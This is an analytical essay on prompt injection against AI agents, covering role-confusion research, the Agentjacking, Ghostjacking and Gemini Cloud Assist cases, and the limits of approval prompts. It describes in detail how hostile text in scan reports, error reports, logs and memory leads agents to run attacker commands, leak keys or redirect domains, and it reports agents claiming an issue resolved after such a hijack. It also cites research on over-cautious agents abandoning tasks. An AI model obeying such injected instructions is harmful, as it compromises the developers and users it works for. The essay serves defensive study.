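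The table probably overstates the confusion in a typical attack, because these conversations contained nothing that looked like tool output. In a separate test with commands hidden in 100 web pages, the commands registered on average as 51% user and 33% tool, even though they were entirely tool output.

Position can mislead a model as well as style. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context registers as system text whether or not it has a system tag. When the researchers inserted a genuine system message 100 tokens into a conversation, it scored only about 5% as system text.

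A model may hold some record of where text came from and still process part of that text as an instruction. Ye and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. A linear probe measures one pattern in those representations, and the model may record the source of the text in another. In ordinary models, Zverev and colleagues found that a linear probe could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers of processing, even in prompts designed to rule out easy clues from wording. But in an ordinary Llama model, an internal pattern associated with instructions was active on 12% of data tokens and 39% of the tokens in injected instructions.

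Other researchers look for signs of the attack itself in a model's hidden states. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses linear probes to detect, before the model writes its first token, whether its context contains an injection. Such results need careful interpretation because a probe can get an excellent score by learning some superficial difference between the clean and injected examples. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes extra checks for this problem. Ye and colleagues took a sensible precaution against it by using identical passages.

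### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion changes what a model does. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b a web page to summarise and a workspace containing a file of simulated credentials. The page included a command to send that file to an outside server. The researchers wrapped the same command in 212 different ways. Some wrappers stated that the text came from the user, some imitated the chat formatting of other models, and some gave no information about the source.

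The wrappers changed how the model represented the command internally. Wrappers that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total, but all of the top 5% by user score. An attacker could therefore claim to be the user and shift the model's internal state toward treating the command as the user's.

The researchers then ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by how strongly the command had registered as user text. The agent tried to send the file 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% of the time in the highest. The score is a prediction because the probe takes its reading before the model generates anything.

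The user score also helped predict success after the researchers controlled for the role each wrapper claimed. They estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in the score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. This makes it less likely that wrappers succeed merely because claiming to be the user is persuasive. But a wrapper that imitates chat formatting might also make the command stand out from the page or suggest that the page has ended, and either could make the agent more likely to obey.

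An experiment by Zverev and colleagues shows more directly that changing the internal label on a piece of text can change whether a model obeys it. They used ASIDE, a modified design that gives data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens. When they gave the injected words instruction embeddings without changing the text, the model carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often. The model was specially built and answered harmless questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial agent.

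### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

Role confusion cannot be the whole explanation, because most ordinary injections fail. Ye and colleagues first tested several OpenAI models as agents on 100 Wikipedia pages that contained hidden, plain commands to send off a credentials file. The attacks succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26% of the time. The rise from 2% to 70% comes from that unusually vulnerable model.

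User-style text under a tool tag registered as 87.6% user in gpt-oss-20b and 85.2% in gpt-oss-120b, yet the larger model almost never followed the plain commands. The confusion score predicts which attacks will work on gpt-oss-20b, but it doesn't explain why the larger model is so much safer. Something besides correctly identifying the text's source must be protecting it.

Ye and colleagues think models resist injections by recognizing known attacks. A model might refuse to upload a credentials file, for example, because the request resembles attacks in its training data. This defense fails when an attacker finds an unfamiliar wording. A model that instead identified the text as tool output could resist it however it was worded, because tool output has no authority. As evidence that models rely on recognition, the researchers cite late-2025 models that did almost perfectly on fixed tests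 but failed nearly every time against people who kept adapting their attacks.

Some evidence from training, however, suggests that models learn something general about rank. Wallace and colleagues found that their model improved against types of attack it had not trained on. OpenAI reported a similar result in March 2026 after training a version of GPT-5 Mini on very simple conflicts, such as a rule to answer only "yes" or "no" followed by a lower-ranked message that tries to make the model break it. The trained model also became better at resisting malicious instructions in tool results, which are a rather different problem. Memorising phrases would not explain these improvements, but models still don't seem to learn rank well enough to rely on the tag when the style of the text conflicts with it.

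A model may also reject an injection because the command is unrelated to the user's task. Summarizing an encyclopedia article doesn't require sending a credentials file to a stranger's server, so a model can treat that command as suspicious without working out who wrote it. The tests by Ye and colleagues do not distinguish between a model rejecting a command for this reason and rejecting it because it remembers known attacks.

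It is harder to say how far this applies to the closed models behind most commercial assistants, because a role probe needs access to a model's internal activations, which companies don't normally release. The four models in the table have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Outsiders can study closed models only through their behaviour. A related attack, which plants text imitating a model's own reasoning, also worked on closed models in late 2025, but Ye and colleagues say the leading ones now mostly resist it. They suspect that these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would mean they still judge a source by its style.

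They also describe a failure that involves no attacker, in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and then treat it as a real one in a later turn. This suggests that closed models can confuse roles too, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the cause is the same because they don't have access to the models' activations.

A model that reliably used the tool tag to identify the source of text would be safe from any instruction in the add_event description. Recognising an attack by looking for odd requests is harder than recognising the source, because opening a settings file can be a normal part of fixing the findings in a scan report.

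## How a request to analyse findings can lead to obeying them

A model can often dismiss an injected instruction as unrelated to the user's task. A scan report is different because the developer is asking about the attacker's text. This could make an assistant more likely to obey the text, for four separate reasons:

- The assistant has to read the attacker's text closely and cannot skip it as irrelevant.
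- Findings come with advice, so an order can pass for a suggested fix.
- Investigating a finding can mean decoding text, following links or reproducing a flaw, and any of these steps may carry out the payload.
- A request such as "fix what you can" gives permission before anyone has read the report, and leaves open whose text may direct the work.

There is good evidence that permission matters, and much less that close reading does.

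### Text that the assistant cannot skip

A model that explains a tool-poisoning finding has to discuss the attacker's command, and will probably quote or paraphrase it.

Asking a model to explain a security finding may be risky because the explanation calls for quoting the finding, including any instruction injected into it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) studied attacks in which the model uses the right tool but fills in one of the inputs as the attacker wants. The models typically copied the injected sentence into their own reasoning and then adopted it, writing the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into the response. Simple classifiers that predicted from a model's internal state whether it would comply scored 0.53 while it was reading the injected text, where 0.5 is guessing, and between 0.82 and 0.90 as it wrote the value. The instruction therefore seems to take effect after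 the model has repeated it, but Russinovich did not compare tasks that require quoting with tasks that don't.

An attack can also succeed when the user's question gives the model no reason to examine the planted text. In *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow*, Guy (2026) gave an assistant access to a knowledge base, a command line and the web, and always asked it the same factual question about a security term. When the relevant page contained suitable planted text, the assistant answered the question but also ran a command and opened a web address. Guy needed hundreds of attempts to find wording that worked, but one version succeeded in 90% of runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

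*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested 20 payloads on the coding editor Cursor with five different user requests. Between 15 and 19 payloads succeeded with each request, even when the developer only asked for a new README file. However, the payloads were in a rules file, which tells the editor how to work on the project. Unlike the evidence in a scan report, a rules file is meant to be followed whatever the developer asks for.

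*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes 3,000 trials in which models turned product documents into customs classifications, inspection reports and similar records. Average attack success ranged only from 59% to 70% across tasks, and the type of payload mattered more. But payloads that told the model to leave something out worked in 27% of predictive-maintenance trials and 78% of quality-control trials. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), models were also more vulnerable when summarising logs than when classifying them. The task can clearly matter, but these experiments did not isolate the effect of having to discuss the injected text.

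### Orders that look like fixes

Scan reports are full of legitimate instructions to upgrade a library, delete a key or restrict a permission. An attacker's instruction in the same style doesn't stand out the way it would in an encyclopedia article.

*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives two pairs of examples in which the attacker wanted the same action from the same model. The attack failed when the text was meant to replace the user's task, for instance with a claim that the task was already complete, but succeeded when the text kept the user's goal and presented the action as a supporting step. According to the paper, these examples do not show how often the difference matters. Guy had a similar experience with Sonnet 4.6, which flagged text disguised as a system instruction but followed text that looked like working documentation and described the command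 as part of an audit trail.

A plausible reason is not always enough to make an injected instruction work. In *Your AI, My Shell*, payloads with a debugging excuse but no heading succeeded 0 times out of 20. They succeeded 17 times when the excuse was replaced by a heading that called them a mandatory first step. One explanation is that mandatory steps are normal in a rules file. If so, an attacker does best by imitating what usually appears where the payload will be placed. In a scan report, that includes advice on fixes.

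Field names offer some protection if the report still has them, because advice doesn't belong in quoted evidence, however reasonable it sounds.

### Investigation that carries out the payload

The most detailed case of an agent going from analysing findings to obeying them is in *Cybersecurity AI*, by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics and Per Mannermaa Rynning of Oracle. They attacked CAI, Alias Robotics' framework for agents that test computer security. An agent with orders to exploit weaknesses fetched a page from the researchers' server. The page contained a note that announced a vulnerability and instructed any agent with orders to exploit it to run a command, part of which was encoded in a way that anyone can reverse.

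The agent treated the encoded string as evidence, reported "I found a vulnerability on the target", and decoded the string to see what it did. Decoding it was reasonable, since an analyst should want to know what an encoded string on a suspect page contains, and decoding a command does not run it. The decoded command would connect the agent's machine to the attacker's server and give the attacker control of a command line. The agent should have recognised this as an attack on itself. Instead it prepared to run the command as the next step in exploiting the target, and the researchers intercepted it. The sequence took less than 20 seconds.

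The agent had confused an attack on the target with an attack on its own machine. The note's wording made this easier because it addressed only agents whose users had asked for exploitation, so obeying the note looked like obeying the user.

In another attack, the page again announced a vulnerability and supplied text to test it with. When the agent sent this text to the server, the agent's own machine replaced part of it with environment variables, which are settings available to running programs. The attacker's server received these variables, including an access key, even though the agent had only tried to reproduce the flaw and had not run a decoded command.

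The researchers tried 14 variants ten times each. Every variant worked at least once, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded. They then added four layers of defence: an isolated environment, a filter on web replies, a block on scripts that decode and run hidden commands, and further checks on the agent's input and output. After that, none of 140 attempts succeeded.

The zero deserves more caution than the 128, because the researchers wrote the attacks, built defences against them and then ran the same attacks again. One filter looks for a phrase that appears in the attack texts, so a reworded attack might get past it, and the researchers admit that the protection is fragile. The study covers only one framework, and the framework's developer did some of the testing. The study also does not establish that the analysis task caused the agent to obey, because the researchers did not give the same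 pages to an agent that was told only to describe them.

### The "treat as data" label

CAI already had a safeguard against such pages. It wrapped web replies in markers that identified them as tool output and told the model to treat them as data. *Cybersecurity AI* claims that the model took these markers as a sign that the content was trustworthy, so the safeguard helped the attacker. If true, this would matter well beyond CAI, because such labels are among the easiest defences to add.

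The evidence does not establish that the label did harm. The attack succeeded with the label in place, which shows only that the label was too weak. To show harm, the researchers would have had to run the same attacks without the label and find a lower success rate, and they report no such comparison. It is also unclear whether all 140 original attempts included the label, because the paper calls the systems "unprotected" in its results but says elsewhere that earlier guardrails were active. The new defences include another label that marks outside content as data only, which would be an odd choice if such labels increased trust.

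Labelling untrusted text can still backfire. Russinovich found that it did more harm than good on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, where it introduced ten successful attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, it reduced the share of successful attacks slightly, from 48% to 42%. These figures do not show whether the labels made the small model treat the text as trusted or merely confused it.

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, kept the attack fixed, added different labels to the context and counted how often the agent failed to refuse the attack, with 60 runs for each label. The attack came through an MCP tool instead of a web page. The tool's stated purpose was to report a computer's status, but it fetched an attacker's command, ran it and sent off the output.

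| Text added | Runs in which the agent did not refuse |
|---|---|
| Inspect the tool's code first, and refuse if you cannot | 10.0% |
| Check only where the tool came from | 86.7% |
| Filler as long as the inspection label | 96.7% |

The label about the tool's origin helped little but showed no sign of doing harm. The inspection label worked much better because it included instructions on what to check and what to do if the check failed. CAI's label described how the model should regard a page but included no such procedure.

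### Permission given in advance

*Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment that varies the user's request while keeping the payload fixed. The experiment used OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files, email and chat posts. Each text contained an ordinary passage followed by a polite request for a further action, such as creating a file or adding a colleague to a chat channel. In one condition, the user asked the agent to report or summarise the text. In the other, the user also asked it to complete the task the text described.

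With that extra permission, unmodified agents carried out the embedded task in 82% to 99% of runs, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 1.5% to 11% without it. The texts were identical, so the difference came from the user's request. However, these figures are averages, and some cases were worse. GPT-OSS-120B created an unrequested file in 30% of runs in one set-up and 47% in another.

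In the condition with permission, obeying the text was correct because the user had explicitly asked for it. "Fix what you can" is vaguer, and it authorises repairs and probably following some of the report's advice, but not every action the report mentions. Wang and colleagues did not test a request of this kind, so their results don't measure how often an agent would interpret it too broadly.

Better recognition of sources would not solve the problem of users giving authority to retrieved text. Whenever the model reads a tool result, Russinovich's defence weakens an internal pattern associated with following injected instructions. On gpt-oss-20b, it reduced successful attacks based on role confusion from 59 to none. In every attack that still succeeded, the user's own request had given authority to the retrieved text. In such cases, a model can correctly identify that an instruction came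 from a tool and still follow it because the user seemed to want that.

A model also may not act on a distinction it has registered. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) placed the same command after a request to execute it and after a request to summarise it. A classifier could usually tell the two cases apart from the internal states of small Qwen and Llama models, even when the researchers controlled for quotation marks and other formatting. In a separate test on Qwen, altering this signal in earlier layers never changed which tool the model chose, but the same kind of alteration in some later layers changed 82% to 98% of choices. The signal can therefore be present in a layer where changing it doesn't affect the model's action.

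An attacker may also invent permission. Han planted a false record in the agent's memory that the user had approved the malicious tool and wanted no further review. Across Han's main tests, the inspection label had cut the share of runs without a refusal from 90.6% to 9.4%. Adding the false record raised the share to 61.7%. A finding containing a claim of approval by the security team might have a similar effect, although Han tested memory, not scan reports.

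Some agents learn from their users' reactions, and they can come to treat permission for one task as permission for later ones. Wang and colleagues had a simulated user ask for embedded tasks and thank the agent for completing them. After 12 such conversations, one version of the agent on GPT-OSS-120B carried out unrequested tasks in 53.5% of runs, up from 4.7%. It had learned written rules from its successes, including one to execute each instruction in a file, which did not depend on what the user had asked for. In another experiment, praising the agent for leaving unrequested tasks alone removed most of the effect. A developer who regularly thanks such an agent for applying a scanner's advice could unintentionally teach it to apply that advice even when asked only to explain it.

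### Reasons for a model to be more careful

A scan report should in some ways be safer than an ordinary web page. The scanner's warning may make the model less likely to follow injected instructions, and a user who asks only for an explanation gives it no reason to run commands or send anything. The low rates that Wang and colleagues found when no permission was given, and Han's results with the inspection label, support this view.

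Warnings in a report are usually meant for the developer. "Deactivate this tool", for example, contains no instruction for an assistant to avoid acting on the tool's description while explaining it. Even a warning addressed to the assistant can fail. In the credentials experiment by Ye and colleagues, the user's prompt warned the agent about malicious injections. In one version of the attack, the agent first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then uploaded them after reading forged reasoning that justified it.

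Models may also be more likely to rely on outside information when a request seems harmless. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested six models as a simulated office assistant that remembered details from earlier sessions. Labels showed whether each detail came from the user or from an outside document. Some requests were for an action, such as paying an invoice, and others only for a draft. The table gives the share of cases in which the model used an outside detail when it had nothing more trustworthy.

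| Model | Request to act | Request for a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Five of the six models were less strict about using outside details when nothing would happen immediately, such as when writing a draft. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the details were genuine and the user could still check the draft. But explaining a finding is more like writing a draft than making a payment, so a model that would refuse to act on the attacker's text may still repeat its claims, and the developer may then act on them.

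Making agents more suspicious can also stop them from completing their tasks. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports tests in which agents were asked to analyse documents containing false warnings. Prompting the agents to be cautious reduced the share of tasks they completed from 80% to 27% on one model, from 67% to 33% on another and from 100% to 13% on a third. Completion rose to 100%, 73% and 100% respectively when the prompt assigned a trust level to each text's source and told the agent to verify a warning before giving up. An attacker who can write into a scan report could use a false warning to stop a repair.

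### Explain, verify and fix

None of these experiments settles whether analysing a finding makes a model more or less likely to obey it. To test that, researchers would need to use the same payload in the same scan report and vary the user's request and the scanner's warning separately. Until then, the add_event report can at least show what each kind of request permits.

| Request | Tool calls it needs | A likely mistake |
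|---|---|---|
| Explain | None, if the report is already in the context | Presenting the attacker's technical reason as true |
| Verify | Reading the tool's description and perhaps its code | Booking a test event in the way the description says |
| Fix | Opening and editing the MCP configuration | Copying the configuration into an event |

A request to explain the report is the easiest kind to monitor. The developer has pasted the report, so the assistant can answer without using a tool, and an attempt to open the settings file is a clear sign that something has gone wrong. But monitoring tool calls won't catch the error if the assistant instead tells the developer that the calendar needs the file's contents.

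Asking an assistant to "verify" a finding can be more dangerous than asking it to "explain" one, even though verifying sounds cautious. If the scanner reports that add_event's description contains an injected instruction, the assistant can confirm this by reading the description. It does not need to find out whether the instruction works, and if it tries the tool to check, it may carry out the attack.

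Reading the code is safer than running the tool, though Han's experiments show that inspection has risks too. In one set of 180 runs, the agent could finish its task only by using the malicious tool. The inspection label reduced completed thefts from 100% of runs to 1.7%. But in 137 runs the agent still exposed sensitive information on the local machine, and in 81 of those it never called the tool. Some agents found the information while looking around, and others read the tool's code, fetched the attacker's command themselves and ran it.

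When a user asks the assistant to "fix" the findings, the repair and the attack may both start by opening the configuration file. In the next tool call, the assistant either deletes the calendar server's entry (the repair) or copies the file's contents into a calendar event (the attack).

Models do not always judge correctly whether an instruction falls within the user's task. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) includes a case in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill and an injected instruction supplies a different recipient and amount. The reference answer classes the instruction as off-topic because it shares an operation with the user's task but not its objective, but a model acting as judge called it on-topic because the payment was part of the same workflow. By the same reasoning, an assistant could treat anything done with the configuration file as part of the repair. The request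 "Remove the calendar server and change nothing else" would lead to the same repair as "fix what you can" but would rule out creating an event.

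## What turns an obeyed instruction into a real action

A model that obeys the description of add_event produces only text. The text is a tool call to create a calendar event, with the contents of the developer's MCP configuration file in one field. The keys in that file leave the machine only when the surrounding software executes the call.

### Whose permissions the software uses

The software checks that the tool exists, that the inputs have the right form, and whether its settings require the user's approval. If they don't, or if the user approves, the software sends the call to the calendar server, which gives the server's owner the keys. The earlier call to read the configuration file went through in much the same way. The assistant runs under the developer's account, so the operating system checked the developer's permissions, which allow reading the file.

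These checks identify the account making the request, which is the developer's in every case, but not who originated the call.

Programmers have long called this failure the confused deputy problem, a name that David C applied to language models. In the textbook case, the deputy is a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run, shared by many users of one computer. The compiler has permission to write usage statistics in a protected folder that also holds the billing records. A user without access to that folder asks the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Neither exceeded their permissions, because the compiler was allowed to write in the folder and the user was allowed to name an output file.

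An operating system can prevent this by making the compiler use the user's own permissions for any file the user names. The author of the add_event description also has no right to read the developer's files, but applying the same fix to an assistant would require a record of whose words led to each tool call.

### A scanner with a login

PortSwigger compares attacks on AI-driven scanners to cross-site request forgery, a confused deputy problem in web browsers. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser attaches to later requests. If a hostile page makes the browser submit a form to that site, the browser sends the cookie too, and the site responds as though the person had submitted the form.

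An AI-driven scanner with a login takes the browser's place, so if a comment on a page leads the model to delete a user, the scanner sends the request from its own session. PortSwigger notes that attackers can present the instruction as a security finding that needs verification, which is part of a scanner's job.

The comparison with ordinary request forgery understates the danger of a scanner. In request forgery, the attacker can cause a request but normally can't read the reply, because the browser keeps it from the hostile page, whereas a scanner reads replies as part of its normal operation. In one attack that PortSwigger describes, the scanner retrieves secrets from an administrators' page during normal testing, and a product review contains an instruction to post them in a public form on the same website. Websites also commonly defend against forgery by putting an unpredictable value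 in each form and refusing any submission without it. A hostile page can't read that value, but a scanner that has loaded the form already has it.

The scanner's position inside a company's private network also matters, because the scanner can construct almost any web request. A PortSwigger tutorial describes how injected text can make a scanner send requests that the company's own routing passes to internal services, then post the replies where the attacker can read them. This lets an attacker who can only comment on a public page reach machines behind the firewall. The tutorial gives no success rates, so a security team can't use it to estimate how often a particular scanner would comply.

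### The conditions for harm

An obeyed instruction can do harm only if the assistant has a tool that can do the harm and access to something worth stealing or damaging. For example, an assistant that cannot read files cannot hand over the developer's keys, even if its model follows an instruction to do so. If the attacker wants data, there must also be a way to send it out. Finally, there must be no effective check between the model's output and the result.

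*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a shorter list of conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can make an agent with all three fetch private data and send it to them. Willison thinks MCP makes it easy to combine the three by accident, since it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. One MCP server for GitHub had all three by itself, because it could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private projects, and publish changes.

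A coding agent with a scan report usually already has two of the three elements, untrusted content and private data, because the report contains other people's text and the project contains the developer's code and keys. The third is the ability to communicate externally, which Willison considers by far the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful.

It is still hard to block every route by which data can leave, including web requests, the addresses of images that load automatically, and links that the user clicks. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, collects cases in which a restriction could be bypassed. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could by default contact only certain domains, but these included Anthropic's own. Researchers got the agent to upload the victim's files to an account on that domain, using the account's key,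 which they had included in the attack.

The web tool in Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat would not visit an address the model had composed itself, because such an address could contain private data, but it would follow links on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a story about needing to find the user's profile. The model spelled out the user's name by following one link after another, and the attack also obtained a home city and an employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

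The trifecta doesn't cover sabotage, which requires only untrusted text and one powerful tool. A scanner can delete a user without access to private data or a way to send it anywhere, so cutting off communication with the attacker would not prevent this.

### Agentjacking

In June 2026, the startup Tenet Security showed in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) that these conditions can all occur in an everyday developer task. The attack, which Tenet calls "Agentjacking", uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. A website that uses Sentry includes a public key in the code it sends to every visitor, so that the visitor's browser can report a crash. The key lets its holder send reports but not read them. Anyone can copy the key and file a false report.

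Tenet's researchers put formatting as well as text in the fields of a report. When Sentry's MCP server returned the report to a coding agent, the formatting made part of it look like Sentry's own guidance, with a section headed "Resolution". That section gave a command to download and run a package from a public registry. According to The Hacker News (2026), a request such as "fix unresolved Sentry issues" was enough to start the attack. The agent fetched the report, took the command for the recommended fix and ran it with the developer's privileges.

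Sentry's server only delivered text. The harm depended on the agent's separate ability to run commands, which most coding agents need for their work. Those commands could reach keys for cloud services, credentials for the project's code and the addresses of private repositories. The attacker did not have to make the agent send these anywhere, because a program running on the developer's machine can contact a server by itself. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, Tenet's test package looked for sensitive settings, measured the size of some configuration files and sent a summary to Tenet.

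Two of Tenet's figures were widely reported and are easy to confuse. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with public keys that would accept a false report, but it is unclear from that count how many of them have connected an agent to Sentry, or let it run commands. The other figure, 85%, is the share of injected errors that succeeded in tests that The Hacker News says covered more than 100 organisations. Neither The Hacker News nor Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, gives the number of attempts.

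The accounts also disagree about what the 85% rate covers. Muncaster applies it to several popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, whereas Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, applies it only to Claude Code. In its post, Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors, which is the number of successes, not of organisations tested. The rate can't be a share of the exposed organisations, since 85% of them would be about 2,030.

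The count of successes is stronger evidence than the success rate. Tenet says it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, so the attack worked on agents that people had set up for their own use. Without the number of attempts, readers can't use the rate to predict how often the attack would work on other agents.

### Why a warning did not stop it

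In both system prompts and skills, which are files of standing instructions for an agent, Tenet also told the agents to ignore untrusted data. The agents ran the command anyway, and Callahan quotes Tenet's conclusion that "You cannot fix this with a better prompt."

Barak Sternberg, one of the researchers, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent that sees what looks like a real problem reasons its way to a repair and treats the repair as the result of its own investigation. In his account, the agent then doesn't apply a warning about outside data, because it no longer treats the command as outside data. This fits Russinovich's observation that models often copy an injected sentence into their reasoning before adopting it. But Tenet observed only behaviour, so the explanation remains a guess about what happens inside the model. The agents may equally have recognised that the command came from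 Sentry and run it because the developer had asked them to fix the errors.

It is also unclear whether the warning helped. Callahan and Muncaster report that agents ran the command despite the warning, but neither gives a separate attack success rate for agents that had it. A warning that halved the number of successful attacks would still have failed in many runs.

### What Sentry did

Tenet says it reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026 and that Sentry acknowledged it the same day. Sentry declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and turned on a filter that blocks one payload string. HEAL Security adds that Sentry pointed to model-side safeguards instead.

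Sentry has a reasonable case that it cannot reliably tell fake error reports from real crashes, because visitors' browsers have to be able to send in errors without logging in. But letting a fake report pass for Sentry's own advice is a separate problem, and an avoidable one, since Sentry's software can tell which fields arrived with the report and which text Sentry wrote. The filter does nothing about this second problem, and an attacker can get round it by changing the payload.

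Sternberg accepts that Sentry cannot see what a customer's agent does with an error after retrieving it. Anthropic doesn't know enough about each company's business to judge whether a new package is legitimate. Sternberg compares this to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had agreed who was responsible for what.

Tenet's test attack had to run a command and download a package, so an approval prompt, a list of permitted packages or an isolated environment without network access could have interrupted it. Tenet therefore overstates its case when it says that every security control misses the attack because each step is authorised. Its own free settings for Cursor and Claude Code, which Callahan describes, require a person to approve any command that comes from an external tool. The settings also mark retrieved content as untrusted, but a similar measure had already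 failed in the tests, so most of the protection presumably comes from the approval.

### Blocked requests that still do harm

In August 2026, Tenet extended the attack to security logs. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a test with Cloudflare, whose firewall correctly blocked a malicious request and logged its text word for word. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent read the attacker's instructions in the log. It changed the records that direct visitors to the company's website so they pointed to the attacker's domain, then reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code.

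The attacker didn't need to exfiltrate any private data to take over the domain, so the lethal trifecta doesn't cover this case. It is also awkward for the security team, because the firewall worked as intended and the log entry showing this carried the instructions to the agent.

In a variant of the attack, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read a false error report and recommended the fake repair it contained. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. A rule against obeying error reports might not have prevented this, because the command reached the coding agent as a recommendation from another agent.

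### Gemini Cloud Assist

An attack can work without commands if a person will take the last step. Google's Gemini Cloud Assist reads logs to answer questions about what is running in a customer's cloud account. The security company Tenable found that outsiders could send it text through the user-agent string of a web request.

Tenable's March 2025 advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, describes an attack through log entries. The attacker sends a request with instructions in a field that the victim's system logs. Later, the victim asks Gemini to explain the log entry. Gemini processes the instructions and includes a link chosen by the attacker in its answer. The victim clicks the link and lands on a page that looks legitimate and may ask for a password.

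Any question that sent Gemini to the logs, such as one about the most recent run of a cloud function, could lead it to the poisoned entry, so the victim did not have to select that entry. The interface hid the full entry, including the attacker's text, behind a button labelled "Additional prompt details". A user who didn't press it saw only an answer from Google's assistant in Google's console.

In this version, the model doesn't need a tool that can change anything, because the person has the access the attacker wants and their browser can open the attacker's link. Tenable also warned that an attacker might use Gemini's connections to other services to act directly, but it gave the misleading link as its main example and rated the risk as medium.

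Tenable reported the problem on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. Google's change stopped log summaries from turning web addresses into clickable links. Each address now appears in full beside the link text that would have hidden it, so readers can see where it leads and have to copy it to go there. This is a sensible fix for the route Tenable found, but it doesn't stop the model from processing instructions in a log. A summary could still include an instruction to grant somebody access or call a telephone number.

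### Asking the user first

For attacks that need a tool call, the obvious check is to ask the user before running it. Claude Code's manual mode works this way. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user sees the proposed action and approves or refuses it.

People approve nearly all proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026 and described "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%. A high approval rate alone proves little, since most proposed actions are harmless and people should approve them.

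Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment the company commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks. Partway through each session, according to Willison, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded what the tester did. Nothing dangerous would have run even if the tester had approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused, or 143 people according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on the change. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

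These results may overstate the risk for developers at work, who have their own files and their employer's systems to lose. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and some may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. But the results also understate the risk in one respect, because the commands were plainly dangerous, whereas an attacker who has planted a false repair will make the command look like part of the job.

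More encouragingly, Wallstreetcn reports that in ordinary use of Claude Code, users refused 39% of the plans Claude proposed, against 3% of single permission requests. Some will have refused a plan because they wanted the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger, but it does suggest that they read a plan before answering. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, while a single command often means little without the steps around it.

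According to Wallstreetcn, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Among users who had written rules to approve some commands automatically, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can do almost as much.

Anthropic responded by having a second model review the calls, and in August it made this the default for most Claude Code plans. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far better than the testers did, but Willison doubts that any such system can catch a well-disguised command. His example is a software library whose instructions include downloading some files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper is malicious, but the request looks like thousands of legitimate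 ones.

The user has the same difficulty, because a person deciding whether to approve a call mostly compares it with what they asked for, and an attacker writes a false repair to match that request. The table applies this to three of the attacks, assuming the agent asks for approval before it acts.

| What the user asked for | What the agent would ask to do | What the user would need to find out |
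|---|---|---|
| Fix the unresolved errors in Sentry | Download and run a package | Who published the package and what its code does |
| Review a request that Cloudflare blocked | Change the website's domain records | Who controls the new destination |
| Fix the findings about add_event | Open the MCP configuration file | What the agent will do with the contents |

In the Sentry case, a careful developer might open the error report to check that the command is there, and would find it under the heading "Resolution". The agent's explanation won't help either, because it comes from the same report. To catch the attack, the developer would have to investigate the package independently, which is the sort of work they were using the agent to avoid.

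The domain change is easier to catch because reviewing a blocked request shouldn't involve changing anything. Approval works best when the harmful action falls outside the task, though the user still has to read the approval prompt.

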